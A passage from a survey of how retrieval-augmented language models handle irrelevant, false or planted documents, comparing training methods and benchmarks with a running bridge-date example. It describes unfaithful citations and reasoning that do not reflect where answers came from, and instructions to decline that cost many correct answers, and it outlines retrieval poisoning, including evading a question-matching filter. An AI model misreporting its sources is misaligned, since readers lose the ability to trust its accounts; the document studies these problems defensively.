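The wording of the prompt matters too. Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025), in *PrismRAG*, tried four versions of the instructions for the reasoning steps on Llama 3.3 70B. A version that stressed saying "I don't know" when information was missing led to 21.4% refusals and 63.2% correct answers. Without that emphasis, refusals fell to 12.1% and correct answers rose to 69.2%. Simply telling the model to think before answering produced about the same share of correct answers (69.3%).

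Training changes the model itself, so the model depends less on the prompt. The training signal can be examples to imitate or rewards for the model's own responses. *Training Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering through Backtracking Correction* (Feng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares two common signals. Marking each document as relevant or irrelevant is cheap but doesn't teach the model why. A full written analysis does, but producing one often means paying for a commercial model, such as GPT-4 for *Chain-of-Note*. Several newer methods avoid much of this cost by having the model write its own examples.

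### Explanations written from the known answer

Wei, Chen and Meng (2024), in *InstructRAG*, start from questions with known answers.

1. A retriever fetches five or ten Wikipedia passages for each training question.
2. Llama 3 8B receives the question, the passages and the answer. It explains which passages are useful and how they lead to the answer. This explanation is the rationale.
3. The same model then learns to write the rationale *r* from the question *q* and the passages *D*, without the answer:

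$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\log p_\theta(r \mid q, D)$$

In the bridge example, the model would receive 1964 as the answer. It might write a rationale saying that D1 and D4 give this year and that D5 describes another bridge. When at least one passage contained the answer, 98% of the rationales contained it too.

A few rationales can also go into the prompt as examples, which requires no training. The table compares the options for Llama 3 8B by loose matching, which may favour longer responses. 2WikiMultiHopQA requires facts from several passages, and ASQA requires longer answers. RetRobust, an earlier method, trains on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages.

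| Method | PopQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultiHopQA | ASQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer from the documents | 62.3 | 71.4 | 56.8 | 43.4 | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| Example answers in the prompt | 63.1 | 74.2 | 60.1 | 45.3 | 42.6 | 57.1 |
| Example rationales in the prompt | 64.2 | 76.8 | 62.1 | 50.4 | 44.7 | 59.6 |
| Trained on answers | 61.0 | 73.9 | 56.6 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 58.3 |
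| RetRobust | 56.5 | 71.5 | 54.2 | 54.7 | 40.5 | 55.5 |
| Trained on rationales | 66.2 | 78.5 | 65.7 | 57.2 | 47.6 | 63.0 |

Training on rationales scored 4.8 points higher on average than training on answers. The paper's headline gain of 8.3% is relative. Putting example rationales in the prompt, without any training, scored slightly higher than training on answers. Training on rationales added another 3.4 points, with the largest gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

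RetRobust did worse than ordinary training on all five datasets, so training with irrelevant passages doesn't seem to be enough by itself. The quality of the rationales also matters. When Wei and colleagues used a template that built rationales by picking out passages containing the answer, performance dropped significantly, because a passage can contain the right words without supporting the answer.

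### Learning from better and worse reasoning

RankCoT trains a model on pairs of good and bad examples, whereas training a model only to imitate rationales gives it no examples of reasoning labelled as bad. To make these pairs, Llama 3 8B reads ten documents one at a time and writes a chain of thought for each. It then answers the question from each chain of thought, which removes stock phrases such as "According to the document". If the result contains the known answer, it becomes a good example $y^+$, and otherwise a bad one $y^-$.

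The model then receives five documents together. A technique called direct preference optimisation raises the probability of the good text and lowers that of the bad text by minimising

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{M(y^+\mid q,D)}{M_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid q,D)} - \beta \log \frac{M(y^-\mid q,D)}{M_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid q,D)}\right)$$

Here *M* is the model in training, $M_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of it from before training, and σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues set β to 0.1. At the start, both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the good text and halves that of the bad text, the loss falls to 0.626.

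In the bridge example, reasoning written from D1 alone would lead to 1964 and serve as a good training example, while reasoning written from D5 alone would lead to 1951 and serve as a bad one. The model would learn to write the reasoning based on D1 even when D5 is also in the prompt.

After training, the output is a summary of the evidence, which the answering model receives instead of the documents. The average score over the six question sets, which include Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, rose from 42.2 with plain RAG to 44.6. The gains were larger when other models answered from the same summaries, from 36.5 to 44.1 for MiniCPM3-4B and from 42.8 to 46.9 for Qwen2.5-14B. MiniCPM3-4B probably benefits partly because a larger model has already summarised the documents.

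The bad examples seem to help. On three of the sets, a model that only imitated good chains of thought averaged 51.2, below plain RAG at 52.7, while RankCoT averaged 55.0. But on TriviaQA questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer, RankCoT recovered less than half of the accuracy lost with plain RAG. Llama 3 8B was right 46.0% of the time without documents, 19.7% with plain RAG and 30.8% with RankCoT.

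*ClueAnchor* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of preference training to help a model find evidence it would otherwise overlook. During training, the model receives the known answer and looks in the passages for a clue that supports it, without restating the answer. In the bridge example, the clue might be D4's description of the ceremony. The model then writes three responses: one from memory, one from the passages, and one from the passages and the clue. The best and worst responses, ranked by a reward for correctness, become a training pair. After training, the model answers without being given a clue.

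The table gives average accuracy over ten question sets, five of which supplied no training questions. RAG-DDR is an earlier method that also samples several responses but rewards only the final answer.

| Model | Plain RAG | RAG-DDR | ClueAnchor without the clue response | ClueAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 54.6% | 57.7% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.5% | 50.9% | 53.7% | 54.4% |

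The gain over RAG-DDR is 3.8 points for Llama and 3.5 for Qwen, but the clue accounts for only about 0.7 points of each. Scores fell more when either of the other two responses was left out, by 7.6 points for Llama and 2.1 for Qwen without the response from memory, and by 8.5 and 2.7 without the response from the passages. Comparing memory with the passages may teach the model when to rely on each.

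Chen and colleagues also tried giving the model the known answer in place of the clue. This did worse than leaving out the clue response (56.3% for Llama and 50.4% for Qwen), probably because a model that can see the answer can earn the top reward with weak reasoning. InstructRAG's rationales also come from a model that has the answer, yet they improved accuracy, so the effect of showing the answer probably depends on the training method.

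### Rewards for judging each passage

A correct final answer doesn't show which passages the model judged correctly. In *VaccineRAG*, Sun, Wang and colleagues therefore reward those judgements directly. They use WebQA, a set of questions whose evidence includes text and images. One question is whether a six-string Estonian kannel has as many strings as an Irish bouzouki. The model summarises each retrieved item, judges whether it is helpful, draws a conclusion from the helpful ones and answers.

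Training starts with a short round of imitation on analyses that GPT-4o wrote and people checked. In the main round, the model writes several responses to each question, and training makes the parts with above-average rewards more likely. For *n* retrieved items, the main rewards are

$$r_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}(H_j = H_j^{*}), \qquad r_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}(C_j = H_j)$$

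Here $H_j$ is the model's judgement on item *j*, $H_j^{*}$ is the correct label, and $C_j$ records whether the conclusion cites the item. A further reward covers the format. The judgement reward $r_h$ affects only the text of the judgements, and the citation reward $r_c$ affects only the conclusion, so a poor conclusion doesn't lower the reward for good judgements.

Suppose the model calls D1, D2 and D4 helpful and cites all three. It has misjudged only D2, so $r_h$ is 0.8. But $r_c$ is 1, because the conclusion matches the model's own judgements, whether or not those judgements are correct. None of these rewards depends on the final answer.

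The test used 858 questions and mixed up to five unhelpful items in with the helpful ones. GPT-4o scored the answers out of 100. Each cell shows the score with no unhelpful items and the score with five.

| Model | No training | Trained on answers | One combined reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 46.8 → 37.3 | 49.5 → 42.1 | 58.5 → 52.6 | 58.9 → 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.4 → 51.8 | 61.9 → 54.7 | 59.9 → 58.9 | 66.3 → 63.7 |
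| InternVL3-8B | 62.3 → 55.0 | 49.0 → 44.5 | 63.5 → 59.0 | 64.2 → 60.4 |

The untrained models lost 7 to 11 points, and those trained with separate rewards lost 3 to 4. The paper reports an "accuracy degradation rate" of 42.45% for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL, which matches the sum of the five losses in points, but the paper's own formula gives about 14%. Training with separate rewards also helped with 15 items from a real retriever, raising scores by 7 to 13 points.

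Feng and colleagues address the related problem that an early misjudgement can distort later ones. Their method starts with the last document. With five documents, the model receives correct judgements on the first four, then has to judge the fifth and answer. It corrects its mistakes using the relevance labels and learns to prefer the corrected version. Next, it receives only three correct judgements, so it must judge the fourth document as well as the fifth. Training continues this way until the model judges all five.

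### Planned reasoning and altered passages

PrismRAG is the only one of the five main methods here that trains on passages with deliberately changed facts. A language model takes a passage that answers a question and changes its names, places or dates. It also makes the question more open, so that both versions seem to offer an answer. A language model given a separate prompt then rates how confusing the altered passage is on a scale from 1 to 5, and the system keeps only passages that score at least 4. PrismRAG then trains its model on the original and altered passages together.

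Kachuee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on 7,753 examples of planning and 2,589 examples with altered passages. Each planning example contains a strategy for the question, written reasoning that follows the strategy, and an answer. A language model grades the reasoning and the answer, and the system tries up to ten times to get a good example.

They tested it on 12 benchmarks covering health, finance, law, customer support and other areas. The factuality score is the share of correct answers minus the share of false ones, so a refusal counts as zero. The average score rose from 78.4% for the untrained model to 83.8%, the reported gain of 5.4 points. Training on answers alone lowered the score to 73.1%. RAFT, an earlier method that trains on irrelevant passages and written reasoning, reached 80.9%.

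The 5.4-point gain was uneven across benchmarks. The score on TechQA, a set of technical support questions, rose from 58% to 82%, which accounts for two of those points. Most of that rise came from fewer refusals and fewer answers that the checking tool could not verify, while false answers rose from 3% to 4%. Scores fell from 83% to 71% on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, and from 93% to 89% on HotpotQA. Eleven of the benchmarks had only 100 questions each, so small differences on them are weak evidence.

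The twelfth, CRAG, had 643 questions with web pages as evidence, and the score on it rose from 34.2% to 39.2%. When either the altered passages or the planning was removed, the score was about 36% or 37%. The paper seems to have swapped these two scores, since its accuracy and error rates without altered passages give 36.1%, not the printed 37.0%. Both parts probably help, but differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

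### What a known answer can teach

These methods require training data that identifies the right answer or passage. InstructRAG, RankCoT and ClueAnchor use the known answer to a question, and VaccineRAG uses labels that mark helpful items. PrismRAG generates questions and answers from documents, which saves labour but relies on the documents being true. If a company applied PrismRAG to a collection that already contained D2, the system could generate the question from D2 and train the model to answer 1972.

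Wei and colleagues report that InstructRAG performs only slightly worse when the model writes its rationales without known answers. But their passages came from Wikipedia and were mostly true. If D2 and D3 were at the top of the list, a model without the answer could easily write a rationale for 1972.

Even a correct training answer helps only if the model can later recognise the right passage without being given the answer. The model can learn to check the town, which rules out D5. But when it writes a rationale, it might reject D2's year only because it was given the right one, and it won't be given the answer for an unfamiliar bridge.

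The same applies to PrismRAG's altered passages. Changing the town in a passage can make it contradict the question, but changing the year usually doesn't. When there is no contradiction, training can teach the model to rely on its memory or on signs that a language model has edited the text, and an attacker can avoid leaving those signs.

### From irrelevant text to false text

The methods differ in the bad passages they use for training and testing.

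| Method | Bad passages in training | Bad passages in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| InstructRAG | Ordinary retrieval errors | Ordinary retrieval errors |
| RankCoT | Ordinary retrieval errors | Ordinary retrieval errors |
| ClueAnchor | Ordinary retrieval errors | Ordinary retrieval errors, and irrelevant passages added on purpose |
| PrismRAG | Passages with altered names, places or dates | The benchmarks' own passages |
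| VaccineRAG | Items labelled unhelpful | Items labelled unhelpful, and ordinary retrieval errors |

The training does transfer to some extent. PrismRAG's altered passages seem to help somewhat with ordinary web pages, and VaccineRAG's training also helps when a real retriever picks the items. Wei and colleagues report that InstructRAG works on question sets outside its training data, but the noise in those sets is of much the same kind.

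ClueAnchor's tests show why resistance to irrelevant text is weak evidence of resistance to false text. When Chen and colleagues added irrelevant passages to questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, ClueAnchor's accuracy fell only from 63.7% to 63.3%. But plain RAG's accuracy also barely changed, from 49.2% to 49.3%, so the added passages did little harm even without ClueAnchor. Replacing relevant passages with irrelevant ones was a harder test, and ClueAnchor's lead over RAG-DDR grew from 6.3 to 7.1 points when 80% of the passages were irrelevant. The items that *VaccineRAG* adds and calls "harmful" are unhelpful but need not contain anything false.

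*Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2024) also finds that irrelevant passages have a comparatively minor effect on capable models. In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested existing models on relevant documents that contradicted each other because some were false. The models handled these badly, even after fine-tuning. Robustness improved significantly when the researchers trained a separate component to recognise misleading documents, or prompted GPT-3.5 to do so. The models are old, but the result suggests that models need to be trained specifically to recognise false documents.

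*RbFT* (2025) trains models on irrelevant documents, low-ranked search results, and documents rewritten to support a misleading answer. A small Llama model invents the answer, and a language model rewrites the retrieved documents to support it. A model trained this way may learn to check documents against its memory, or it may only learn to recognise the rewriter's style. To tell which, one would have to test it on false documents written by a different model or a person.

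To test whether learning to handle irrelevant text also helps a model resist planted text, one could train one model on InstructRAG's rationales and another on the answers to the same questions, then attack both. The poisoning tests that Zhang and colleagues ran on Natural Questions would be a suitable setting, since InstructRAG is one of the seven defences they tested. If the model trained on rationales accepted the attacker's answer less often, training on rationales would have helped against planted text too.

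## When reasoning follows the misleading document

Written reasoning can preserve an error as easily as it can correct one. A model that reads D2 first may write that the bridge opened in 1972, then treat D3 as confirmation and D1 as a mistake. Each sentence builds on the ones before it, so an error in the first can affect all the rest.

### NoisyBench

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyBench, which adds distracting text to 11 existing datasets. Three datasets test retrieval (SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue), and three test reasoning in logic, mathematics and science. Another three, grouped under alignment, contain multiple-choice questions about self-awareness, survival instinct and social bias. The last two are simulated retail and airline tasks in which the model uses tools. Each of the 2,766 questions appears in four conditions: without distractors, with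 random documents, with a random chat history, and with hard negatives.

The hard negatives for the retrieval sets came from the original datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those for most of the other sets, and a filter discarded any that changed the correct answer or gave it away. NoisyBench therefore tests resistance to distraction more than resistance to false information.

The paper's headline result is a drop of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art" models. The 80% drop was in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Hard negatives cut the small model's average score from 32.4 to 6.3. Lee and colleagues average scores using the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. This model scored 0.8 on the retail tasks, and its ordinary average fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best score without distractors,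 fell 38% by the harmonic mean and 29% by the ordinary one.

Another of the paper's headline claims, that even random text breaks alignment, needs correcting. The paper cites Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on the social-bias questions, but in its own table 60.5 is the score with hard negatives, and the score with random documents is 90.0.

### Seven models on three retrieval sets

The average combines tasks that have little in common, so the retrieval scores are more useful here. Each cell gives the score without distractors and the score with hard negatives.

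| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 → 64.0 | 84.0 → 33.0 | 87.3 → 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4 → 59.2 | 77.0 → 31.0 | 82.0 → 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.4 → 41.4 | 70.0 → 63.3 | 80.0 → 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 → 37.6 | 77.0 → 72.4 | 85.0 → 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 54.4 → 41.5 | 65.0 → 28.0 | 75.0 → 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 52.8 → 31.7 | 75.8 → 29.0 | 70.0 → 16.2 |
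| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36.0 → 21.1 | 73.0 → 26.0 | 60.0 → 8.1 |

The harm from distractors depends on both the model and the dataset, so the average is a poor guide to how a particular system will behave. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than half of its score on MultihopRAG and MuSiQue, which require facts from several passages, but only 1.6 points on SealQA. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b lost only 7 and 5 points on MultihopRAG, and about 20 on SealQA. Distractors therefore don't consistently do more harm when a model has to combine evidence.

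Random documents usually did less harm than hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost at most 3 points to them on any of the three sets. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception on MultihopRAG, where its score fell to 41.0 with random documents, far below its score with hard negatives.

Most of these scores are pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right, with *k* set to eight where the original dataset gave no value. A user who asks only once would probably get a right answer less often.

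Lee and colleagues also gave the models tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The tools raised scores when there were no distractors, but when there were distractors, the models did worse with tools than without them. A model that calls a retriever because of a misleading passage may fetch more text like it.

NoisyBench shows that reasoning protects poorly against distractors. But all seven models write out their reasoning, so without a comparison with models that answer directly, we can't tell whether reasoning makes a model more vulnerable.

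### Reasoning length and error

Lee and colleagues sorted question-distractor pairs into five groups by how closely the two texts matched. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer output, so the extra reasoning wasn't simply a response to a longer prompt. Lee and colleagues call this inverse scaling, meaning that more computation leads to worse answers.

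The reasoning itself might cause the errors. A model that writes three paragraphs about whether D5 describes the right bridge has more chances to wrongly settle on 1951. But the same pattern would appear if similar distractors made the question harder, and that difficulty caused both the longer reasoning and the mistakes. The five groups also mix random documents, chat histories and hard negatives. The most similar group probably consists largely of hard negatives, so the kind of distractor changes along with the length of the reasoning.

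Studies of mathematics problems without distractors suggest that difficulty explains much of the link between longer reasoning and wrong answers. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) finds that wrong answers tend to come with longer reasoning, but also that reasoning gets longer as problems get harder. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy reached 93.3% for responses somewhat shorter than average and fell to 44.4% for the longest tenth. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy was still 84.4% for its longest tenth, only a few points below its best. If length itself caused errors, Qwen's accuracy would probably have fallen more. The paper treats an unusually long response from DeepSeek-R1 as a sign that the model is struggling.

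A better comparison uses several responses to the same question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measures each response against the average length of the correct responses to its question, which largely removes differences in difficulty. The models got easy questions right and the hardest ones wrong almost regardless of length. On questions they solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length and fell for much shorter and much longer responses. So both reasoning for too long and stopping too early may reduce accuracy. But this comparison doesn't settle the cause, because a model that makes a mistake may write more while trying to correct it.

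Distractors can also lower accuracy without making the reasoning much longer. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models that read images as well as text. Distracting text in the question lowered accuracy and lengthened the reasoning, while distracting objects in the image lowered accuracy with little change in length. A limit on reasoning length would therefore not prevent all of the harm. Measuring how much it would prevent in RAG would require cutting off or extending the reasoning on the same question with the same distractor. Lee and colleagues set reasoning effort to high wherever a model allowed it, so their results don't provide this measurement.

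Their other measurements are more useful as warning signs. As the number of hard negatives rose from zero to ten, the models' token probabilities became more spread out, meaning the models were less certain. *NOVA* measured stated confidence instead, which stayed about the same or rose when bad passages were present. The results may differ because a model can become less certain word by word without reporting it.

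### Rewarding the use of the right passage

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies. Prompting the models to find and use the relevant documents changed the average only slightly for the two Qwen models. For the distilled Llama, it raised the average from 6.3 to 14.4 with hard negatives but lowered it from 23.0 to 16.7 with random chat histories. Methods that automatically rewrite the prompt or keep notes between questions helped little. Fine-tuning on examples with distractors usually made the models worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models forgetting earlier skills.

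Reinforcement learning, which *VaccineRAG* also uses, worked better. The basic version rewards only correct answers, regardless of whether the model used the helpful passage, remembered the answer or guessed. The paper's own method, Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), adds a second reward for copying or paraphrasing the helpful information in a marked part of the reasoning. A judge model checks this part against the known helpful text.

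The table gives scores with hard negatives. The rows for all tasks use the paper's harmonic mean. The retrieval rows are ordinary averages of the three retrieval sets, calculated here from the paper's figures.

| Model | Tasks | Untrained | Prompt | Fine-tuned | Reward for right answers | RARE added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | All 11 | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Retrieval | 26.5 | 27.7 | 18.4 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
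| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | All 11 | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Retrieval | 18.4 | 17.1 | 16.5 | 36.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | All 11 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Retrieval | 48.3 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

Across all tasks, RARE adds about two points to the reward for right answers for every model. The retrieval results are less consistent. Qwen3-4B gained only 3.2 points in total, the distilled Llama did better without RARE, and the prompt helped Qwen3-30B-A3B almost as much as RARE did. That last result is closer to the modest gains from prescribed notes in other tests.

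Small differences in this table should be read with caution because the untrained Qwen3-4B averages 24.6 here but 32.7 in the main results under the same condition. The paper doesn't explain the gap.

Like the training methods in the previous section, RARE requires the helpful text to be identified in advance, so it may not teach a model to rely on the sentence in D1 that gives the year rather than the similar sentence in D2.

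Asking a model to reason over two competing answers has also given mixed results. Jin and colleagues tested methods in which the model compares its answer from memory with its answer from the documents. Some methods gave more correct answers when the passages were false but lost a lot of accuracy when the passages were correct. Others kept that accuracy but still did poorly when the passages were false.

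### The same models with reasoning on and off

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison that NoisyBench lacks, testing several of its 24 models with reasoning both on and off. The search part uses HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and corrupts what the search tool returns. The corruptions include failed calls, missing text, false statements, misleading content and irrelevant additions. A language model generated them from a prompt tuned to disrupt a strong reference model as much as possible while keeping each task solvable.

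The table shows scores on the search tasks out of 100, first without and then with corrupted results.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38 → 30 | 39 → 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34 → 29 | 35 → 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28 → 20 | 27 → 22 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44 → 36 | 45 → 37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 47 → 39 | 47 → 36 |
| Qwen3-Max | 31 → 24 | 49 → 33 |

For the first five models, reasoning made almost no difference to either score. The reported standard deviations are one to four points, so even GLM-4.6's three-point loss could be noise. Qwen3-Max lost more with reasoning on, both in points (16 instead of 7) and relative to its starting score, but it started so much higher that it still finished nine points above its result without reasoning. Leaving reasoning on is therefore the better setting for Qwen3-Max.

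Reasoning helped more on τ²-Bench, a set of tasks that involve several exchanges with a simulated user. When tool results were corrupted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 57 with reasoning and 48 without, and GLM-4.6 scored 56 and 48. Perhaps reasoning helps a model notice that a call has failed and try again. The benchmark mixes failed calls with false statements, so its scores can't show how much reasoning helps with either one alone.

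### Distractors and contradictions in logic rules

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) describes a more controlled test that uses simple rules instead of documents. The researchers gave 16 open models a chain of four rules, such as "if A then B" and "if B then C", and asked whether the last item was true. They then added 1 to 128 rules about unrelated items. The items had random strings as names, so the models couldn't use anything they had memorised. Each model answered 20 versions at each step, and for most models the test stopped once accuracy fell below 95%.

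Several reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B, still got everything right with 128 distractors, but a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell to 65% with 64. Among models that answer directly, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 3 27B were also perfect with 128, while Llama 3.1 8B fell to 90% with 32. With 20 trials, one mistake lowers a score by five points, so the smaller differences mean little. But the results do show that some reasoning models can ignore many distractors, and that some models can do so without reasoning. Unrelated rules are also easy to ignore because they share no names with the question, whereas D5 shares its name with the right bridge.

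The same study includes the best evidence in favour of reasoning. Islam and colleagues added a statement that contradicted a middle step of the chain and counted "Indeterminate" as the right answer. Six of the seven models that answer directly never gave it, and the seventh gave it once in 320 trials. Most of the reasoning models gave it in roughly 40% to 75% of trials, but one gave it in only 7.5%. The prompt offered "Indeterminate" as an option but didn't tell the models to use it for contradictions, so some may have noticed the contradiction and answered "True" anyway.

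A model that notices that D1 and D2 disagree still has to decide what to do about it. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) scored noticing a conflict and handling it separately, using an AI agent's stored memories instead of documents. Adding six distracting memories lowered the score for noticing a conflict from 3.17 to 3.02 on a four-point scale, as judged by a Claude Opus model. The three scores for handling the conflict started lower, between 1.8 and 2.5, and fell by 0.13 to 0.19. The paper concludes that distractors weaken handling more consistently, but all of these changes are small, and the low starting scores for handling are the bigger problem.

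### A single misleading document against newer models

Newer models still seem to have this problem. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents, which search repeatedly and collect evidence before answering. Adding one misleading document cut accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points in four models that did well on clean tasks. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, Gemini 3.5 Flash fell to 26.0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo v2.5 each fell to 1.0%. With the document present, the models gave the false answer on 73% to 98% of the tasks they had solved without it.

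In a closer look at 100 tasks, GPT-5.4 retrieved the true information every time, with or without the misleading document, so a lack of evidence doesn't explain its failures. But with the misleading document, its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the number of runs that completed the whole route to the evidence fell from 45 to 16. It may have stopped checking once it found an answer that looked finished. A different agent program, MiroFlow, did slightly better with the misleading document (22.0%) but worse on clean tasks (70.0%).

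These losses are much larger than the 42.8% success rate that *DenialRAG* reported for a single planted text against frontier models. The two tests use different questions and kinds of system, so neither figure can be treated as a general rate. Still, *DRNOISE* suggests that letting a model search for longer helps little if one convincing false document can end the search.

Irrelevant documents remain a problem for new models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a base model from November 2026, describes a test in which documents that did not contain the answer lowered the model's scores by 30% to 40% compared with no documents at all. Training on questions with irrelevant context reduced the loss to 10%. The model had not had the later training that produces a reasoning model, so the result mainly shows that models still have to be trained to resist distractors.

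### Recognising a mismatch and answering from it anyway

Written assessment works as a defence only if the answer follows from it. Schuster's models sometimes rated one source as more credible and then preferred the other. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with a more direct test in *MisleadQA*. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, each with three short passages. One passage gives the right answer (like D1), one makes a true statement about the wrong place, time or thing (like D5), and one makes a false statement about the right one (like D2). Both misleading passages support the same wrong answer, and every question includes "Insufficient information" as an option.

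The researchers looked at questions that each of six open models could answer without any passage. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer.

| Passages in the prompt | True, about something else | False, about the right thing |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage only | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Correct passage, then misleading | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Misleading passage, then correct | 1.4% | 38.1% |

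A correct passage almost eliminates the errors caused by a document like D5. It also protects against a document like D2, but much less if the false passage comes first. In the bridge example, D2 has the highest relevance score, so a system that orders documents by relevance would put it ahead of D1. Placing the most trusted source first might therefore be an easy precaution. In this test, though, the passages came after the question, so the first passage was also the closest to it, and Wang and colleagues can't tell whether its effect came from being first or from being closest to the question.

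In a separate request, the models judged whether each passage applied to the question. They recognised only 62% of the true but misplaced passages as inapplicable, even though every passage named its place, time or subject. When they did recognise one, they still chose its answer 20% of the time. OLMo-2-13B raised that average by doing so 62% of the time, but the other five models still averaged about 12%.

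This is evidence that a model can make the right judgement and fail to act on it, but it doesn't test written reasoning. The models answered with a single letter, with reasoning switched off, and the judgement wasn't in the prompt when they answered. A model that first writes "this passage is about another town" could use that sentence when answering, and might well do better. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to screen the questions but tested only models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, so the gap may be smaller in the best current models.

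Telling the models to use only applicable passages, and otherwise to decline, prevented some wrong answers but lost many more right ones. When the models had only the misplaced passage, wrong answers fell from 29% to 15%, but right answers fell from 57% to 7% because the models declined so often. The instruction also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when the models had only the correct passage.

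### Citations added after the answer

A citation may not show where an answer came from. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document influenced the statement. A model that remembers 1964 from training could write that year and then cite D1 because it matches. The citation would be correct but unfaithful, and a reader who opened D1 would find nothing wrong.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this by copying a few words between passages.

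1. The model answers from five passages and ends every sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four words from a sentence in the answer and add them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether the citation has moved to the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article was still in the prompt.

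With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this happened for 14.0% of cited sentences on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other Wikipedia-based sets, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. The paper puts the Wikipedia rate at about one citation in seven, but pooling the three sets gives closer to one in eight. Without the added words, the prompt is identical to the original and the citation doesn't move, so the added words must have caused the change.

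Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents built from the same model, all trained with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully. The test would probably have detected a change of about seven points, so a smaller improvement remains possible. One agent, R-Search, did three points worse on the web pages. These agents normally run their own searches but here received five fixed passages, which may have affected their behaviour.

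The model might simply have been following its instruction to cite its passages, since the altered passage does contain words from the answer. The researchers didn't check by hand how often this explanation applies. Even so, a few copied words can lead a model to cite a passage instead of better evidence, and an attacker could use this to make a planted page look like the source of a correct statement.

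The reasoning text can be unreliable in the same way. According to Khan and Bhuyan, a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found that the written reasoning of two of these agents did not always match their searches, the information they retrieved or their final answers. RARE rewards the model for quoting the helpful passage, which should make the reasoning easier to check. But a model could quote D1, earn the reward and still take the year from memory.

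Reasoning seems more dependable when the model's only task is to check a citation. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4's recall on hard cases from 64.0% to 82.0%, while the false-positive rate barely changed (14.6% and 14.4%). A system could run such a check after writing an answer. The check would probably catch the citation to the Batman cartoon, but it would accept a citation to D2 for the year 1972, because D2 gives that year.

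## What the tests of these defences show

A defence can score well in a test for a reason that wouldn't hold against a real attacker. Suppose D2 opened with the user's question, "When did the bridge open?", and then gave the false year. Few genuine pages contain a user's question word for word, so a filter that checked only for the question would remove D2 and keep the archive record and the newspaper. The attacker could get past this filter by deleting the question from D2.

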